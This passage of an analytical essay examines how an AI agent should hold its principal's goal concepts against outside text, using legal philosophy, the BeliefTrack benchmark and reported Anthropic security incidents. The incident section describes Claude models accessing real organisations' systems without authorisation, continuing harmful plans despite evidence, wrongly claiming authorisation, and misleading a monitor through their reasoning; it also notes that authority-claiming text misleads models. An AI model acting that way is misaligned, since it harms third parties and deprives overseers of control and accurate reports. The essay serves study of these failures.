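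He distinguished this from vagueness, which a more precise rule can fix. People can agree that a man counts as tall at 1.835 metres, but they can't write rules for possibilities they haven't thought of. The word "mother" worked well until one woman could provide the egg, another carry the child and a third raise it. Accounts that belong to programs pose the same problem for the word "user".

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a similar problem in law in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of the word's meaning and the debatable ones its penumbra. A company expects its agent to handle the penumbra sensibly, and what the agent has read will affect how it does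 so.

Lon Fuller thought even the core was uncertain. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he asked whether the rule would keep out a working army truck that local people wanted to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. He also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man dozes upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled down with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. Fuller suggested that a judge could fine the second man, free the first and still be faithful to the law. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Fuller was attacking the idea that language alone fixes a core, and that he probably disagreed little with Hart about the penumbra.

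The account-protection agent could face a case like the truck. Suppose the company defines a threat as a sign-in made without the account holder's permission, then hires a tester to try to break into accounts. The tester's sign-ins fit the definition, but locking him out would defeat the purpose of hiring him.

But these examples don't justify letting strangers decide what the rule means. Fuller settles his cases by asking what the rule is for, and the company decides what its own rule is for. If it leaves a word undefined, the agent should work out what the company would want rather than let a blogger decide. The agent should let the tester in if the company says that he is working for it, but not because of a claim on a web page. Also, according to Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), Hart answered critics who made too much of hard cases by arguing that doubt about some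 applications of a law doesn't make the law unclear in general.

The premise therefore still holds, but a fixed goal concept has to mean one that stays faithful to the principal's purpose, not a fixed list of cases. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for failing to separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. In a new case, it may be undecided whether the company's word applies, or it may be settled without the agent knowing. Either way, the agent has a reason to ask the company.

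### Sources that the user asked for

An employee who asks the agent to research new kinds of account theft wants it to learn from people outside the company. The agent may also have to defer to those people on what some words mean. Shapiro and Roberts discuss the view, associated with Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, that people use "gold" for whatever science finds gold to be. Similarly, a company that writes "block malicious software" may mean whatever specialists class as malicious. If so, an agent that adopts the specialists' latest classification is following the company's definition.

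This works less well for "threat" and "user". Shapiro and Roberts point out that people classify things according to their purpose. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. A security firm may class every hotel sign-in as suspicious because it wants to study theft, but the company has to decide whom to let into an account. The company can rely on the firm to explain how thieves work and still decide for itself which customers to lock out.

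The company can also delegate a definition, for example by telling the agent to use a government agency's list of banned programs. The premise doesn't exclude such a source. The agent still has to judge how far the delegation extends. A request to read about theft lets it use what it learns about thieves, but it would need a clearer instruction before letting an author redefine "threat".

### When a fact raises a question of meaning

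The hardest objection is that a new fact can make the old criterion incomplete. Suppose a report describes customers who give a fake budgeting app access to their accounts because they think it comes from the company. The report is purely factual, but the agent now has to decide whether permission obtained by deception counts as permission. If any answer changes the goal, the agent can't fully use the report without breaking the rule against changing criteria.

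Formal theories of belief offer only limited help. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) distinguishes belief update, which applies when the world has changed, from belief revision, which corrects a wrong description of an unchanged world. Both concern what is true, but the budgeting app case also depends on what the company wants to count as theft.

These theories also commonly include a postulate called success, which requires the agent to accept new information in full. *AGM-Bench* uses this postulate, among others, to test whether language models revise beliefs rationally. An agent that applied it to every web page would believe whatever strangers wrote there, so the postulate suits information that someone has already vetted.

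A better reply to the objection is to distinguish extending a criterion from reversing it. While nobody was deceiving customers, both readings of "permission" gave the same answer in every case. Adding a clause about deception should change none of the agent's labels for the 200 sign-in records, but treating hotel sign-ins as threats will change some of them. The premise can then be narrowed to the claim that an agent changes the goal when it reverses the criterion in cases the principal has already settled. In other cases, unvetted content may raise a question that the principal should answer.

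If the company has given only a six-word instruction and no examples, though, an agent could call almost any change an extension.

### BeliefTrack: when to update, keep or ignore

Anchoring also depends on whether agents can take facts from a text and ignore everything else. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple form of this skill with a benchmark, BeliefTrack. In one task, the model gets a list of possible rules and sees sets of three numbers, each set labelled yes or no according to a hidden rule. It has to report which rules are still possible. If the set 3, 8, 1 is labelled yes, the model should eliminate "ascending order" and keep "sum greater than 10". If a later message corrects the label to no, it should restore the first rule and eliminate the second. In the other task, the model uses meter readings to find faults in a circuit.

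The researchers counted three kinds of failure. In a failed stay, the model abandons a correct answer although the new evidence only repeats information it already had. In a failed update, it doesn't reach the right answer after a correction. In a failed isolation, irrelevant text turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The table gives failure rates for the number task.

| Model and method | Failed stay | Failed update | Failed isolation |
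|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unchanged | 99.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with instructions for tracking evidence | 79.0% | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the number task | 0.0% | 2.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, unchanged | 47.0% | 60.0% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with instructions for tracking evidence | 49.0% | 69.0% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on the number task | 6.0% | 8.0% | 18.6% |
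| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on the circuit task | 31.0% | 34.0% | 41.9% |

These rates are high partly because a test counts as failed if any of several repeated runs fails. With five repeats, for example, a model that failed independently in 13% of runs would fail about half the tests. Both models are also small, and the isolation rates for Qwen3.5-9B come from only 43 tests. But in a pilot study, GPT-5.2 and two other large models also made substantial errors.

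During training, the model's reward was the number of rules on both its list of surviving rules and the correct list, divided by the number on at least one of them. If the correct list has two rules and the model gives those two plus a wrong one, the reward is 2/3. Training cut failure rates by 70.9% on average. It also reduced failed isolations, although the training examples contained no irrelevant text.

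In BeliefTrack, the untrained models were bad at both updating and resisting misleading text, and the same training improved both. This matters for anchoring because a company may not have to make an agent slow to update in order to make it hard to mislead.

Text that claimed authority caused more failed isolations than flattery or pressure did, which suggests that confident articles could mislead agents. BeliefTrack is also easier than real reading because it clearly marks what counts as evidence and lists every possible answer in advance, which rules out unforeseen cases like Waismann's strange gold. Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained to filter too much could ignore legitimate feedback from users.

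### Anthropic's incidents: a false description that held

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which an agent should have updated. Claude models were doing security exercises that their instructions described as simulations without internet access. A configuration error let them reach the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

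The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic later showed each tool result from that run to separate copies of the model, without the earlier history. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. It treated 72% of the results as part of the simulation and did not address whether the rest were real. The gap was smaller for an internal research model while it was investigating whether its surroundings were real. The figures were 66% for the separate copies and 31% during the run.

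The incidents are consistent with the argument for anchoring, because "this is a simulation" is a factual claim and, under that argument, unvetted content may correct facts. The incidents do count against the cruder rule that an agent should believe its instructions over anything it reads. The evidence that could have corrected Mythos 5 arrived in tool results, so training an agent to discount tool results in general would make this failure more likely.

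The false description explains only part of what happened. Anthropic reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to a harmful plan, with stronger evidence that the systems were real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged that they might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead with the plan in about 45% of runs either way. An unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, although in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated one. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models reasoned with a bias towards continuing and acted recklessly. Mythos 5 may have held to the false description partly because it justified finishing the task.

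Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it had found a real company, but the company's name was nearly identical to the fictional target's, and the instructions did not list the permitted systems. When Anthropic asked whether it had authorisation, the model said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it did not.

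In reruns, Opus 4.7 acted against the company about 69% of the time. The rate was about 67% with further evidence that the company was real, but fell to 23% with a notice forbidding access and to zero with a firmer note from the operator. So the model mostly had the facts right, but it had applied "target", a goal concept, to a company that its principal never meant. A list of permitted systems would have helped Opus 4.7, whereas Mythos 5 needed to give up a false belief.

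Newer models behave better, but still not reliably. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

### Three policies for a compromised tool

Suppose the company defines a sign-in as safe if a certain identity-checking tool confirms it. The agent then finds a report from a well-known security firm that thieves have broken into the tool and can make it confirm anyone. The agent could keep its definition regardless of what it reads, revise it when the evidence is good, or propose the revision to a principal and wait for a decision.

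This example compares the harms using invented numbers. If the report is true, thieves take five accounts an hour for as long as the agent relies on the tool. If the agent stops relying on it, 200 genuine customers an hour are locked out. The company considers one stolen account as bad as 100 lockouts. The table shows the harm over 24 hours, measured in lockouts, if staff always reach the right answer and nobody corrects an agent acting alone.

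| Policy | Cost if the report is true | Cost if it is false | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never revise | 12,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Revise on evidence | 4,800 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Propose, answer after 2 hours | 5,400 | 0, plus staff time | 2,700 |
| Propose, answer after 12 hours | 8,400 | 0, plus staff time | 4,200 |

If the agent must wait two hours for an answer, revising on its own is better than asking only if the report is at least 89% likely to be true. The threshold falls to about 57% if the wait is 12 hours. A company whose staff go home at night therefore has more reason to let the agent act on its own.

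If an agent never revises a goal concept, forged reports can't change it, but the agent will keep trusting a tool after everyone else has stopped. Someone at the company also has to notice every relevant change and rewrite the definition.

An agent that revises a goal concept in response to evidence responds fastest, but it has to judge whether each report is credible, and some may be written by attackers. If attackers learn that a convincing article makes the agent drop a tool, they will publish more of them, and any given report will be less likely to be true. A report's phrasing may also affect whether the agent believes it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues classify expressions of belief by features such as certainty and tone to test how each feature affects whether a model accepts the belief.

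There is also little evidence yet that software for weighing evidence solves the problem. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a memory system that updates probabilities as evidence arrives. The system scored 69.62 for accuracy, while a version that kept only the newest value scored 72.46. The benchmark rarely contained conflicting sources, so the result doesn't show how the system would handle a disputed report.

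Asking a principal takes time and attention, and it works only if the agent has a way to ask. In the fourth Anthropic incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task when it could no longer reach its target. The command to abandon the task failed because of another configuration error, and the model went on into outside systems, even as it tried to give up seven more times. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a working way to stop, that model abandoned the task in every rerun that started soon after its target went down. In reruns that started at a later point, when it was questioning whether its surroundings were real, it abandoned the task only 40% of the time.

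Developers may also train agents not to ask clarifying questions. Of two versions of Mythos 5, Anthropic chose the one its employees found more usable. That version's training penalised unnecessary clarifying questions and left out some exercises that taught the model to respect boundaries. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. It did not separate the effect of this omission from that of the penalty, so it is unknown how much the penalty contributed to the model's behaviour.

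The principal can be misled too. When an Anthropic monitor read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. An employee who read only the agent's case for dropping the tool might be misled in the same way, so the agent should send the report along with its proposal.

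The company can reduce the harm from waiting by authorising a temporary precaution in advance, such as a phone call to confirm each sign-in that the tool approves. This wouldn't change the definition of a threat, though a forged report could still inconvenience customers until the precaution expired. The company could also avoid much of the dilemma by defining a threat only by whether the account holder gave permission. The tool's confirmation would then be only evidence of permission, and the agent could trust it less without changing its definition of a threat.
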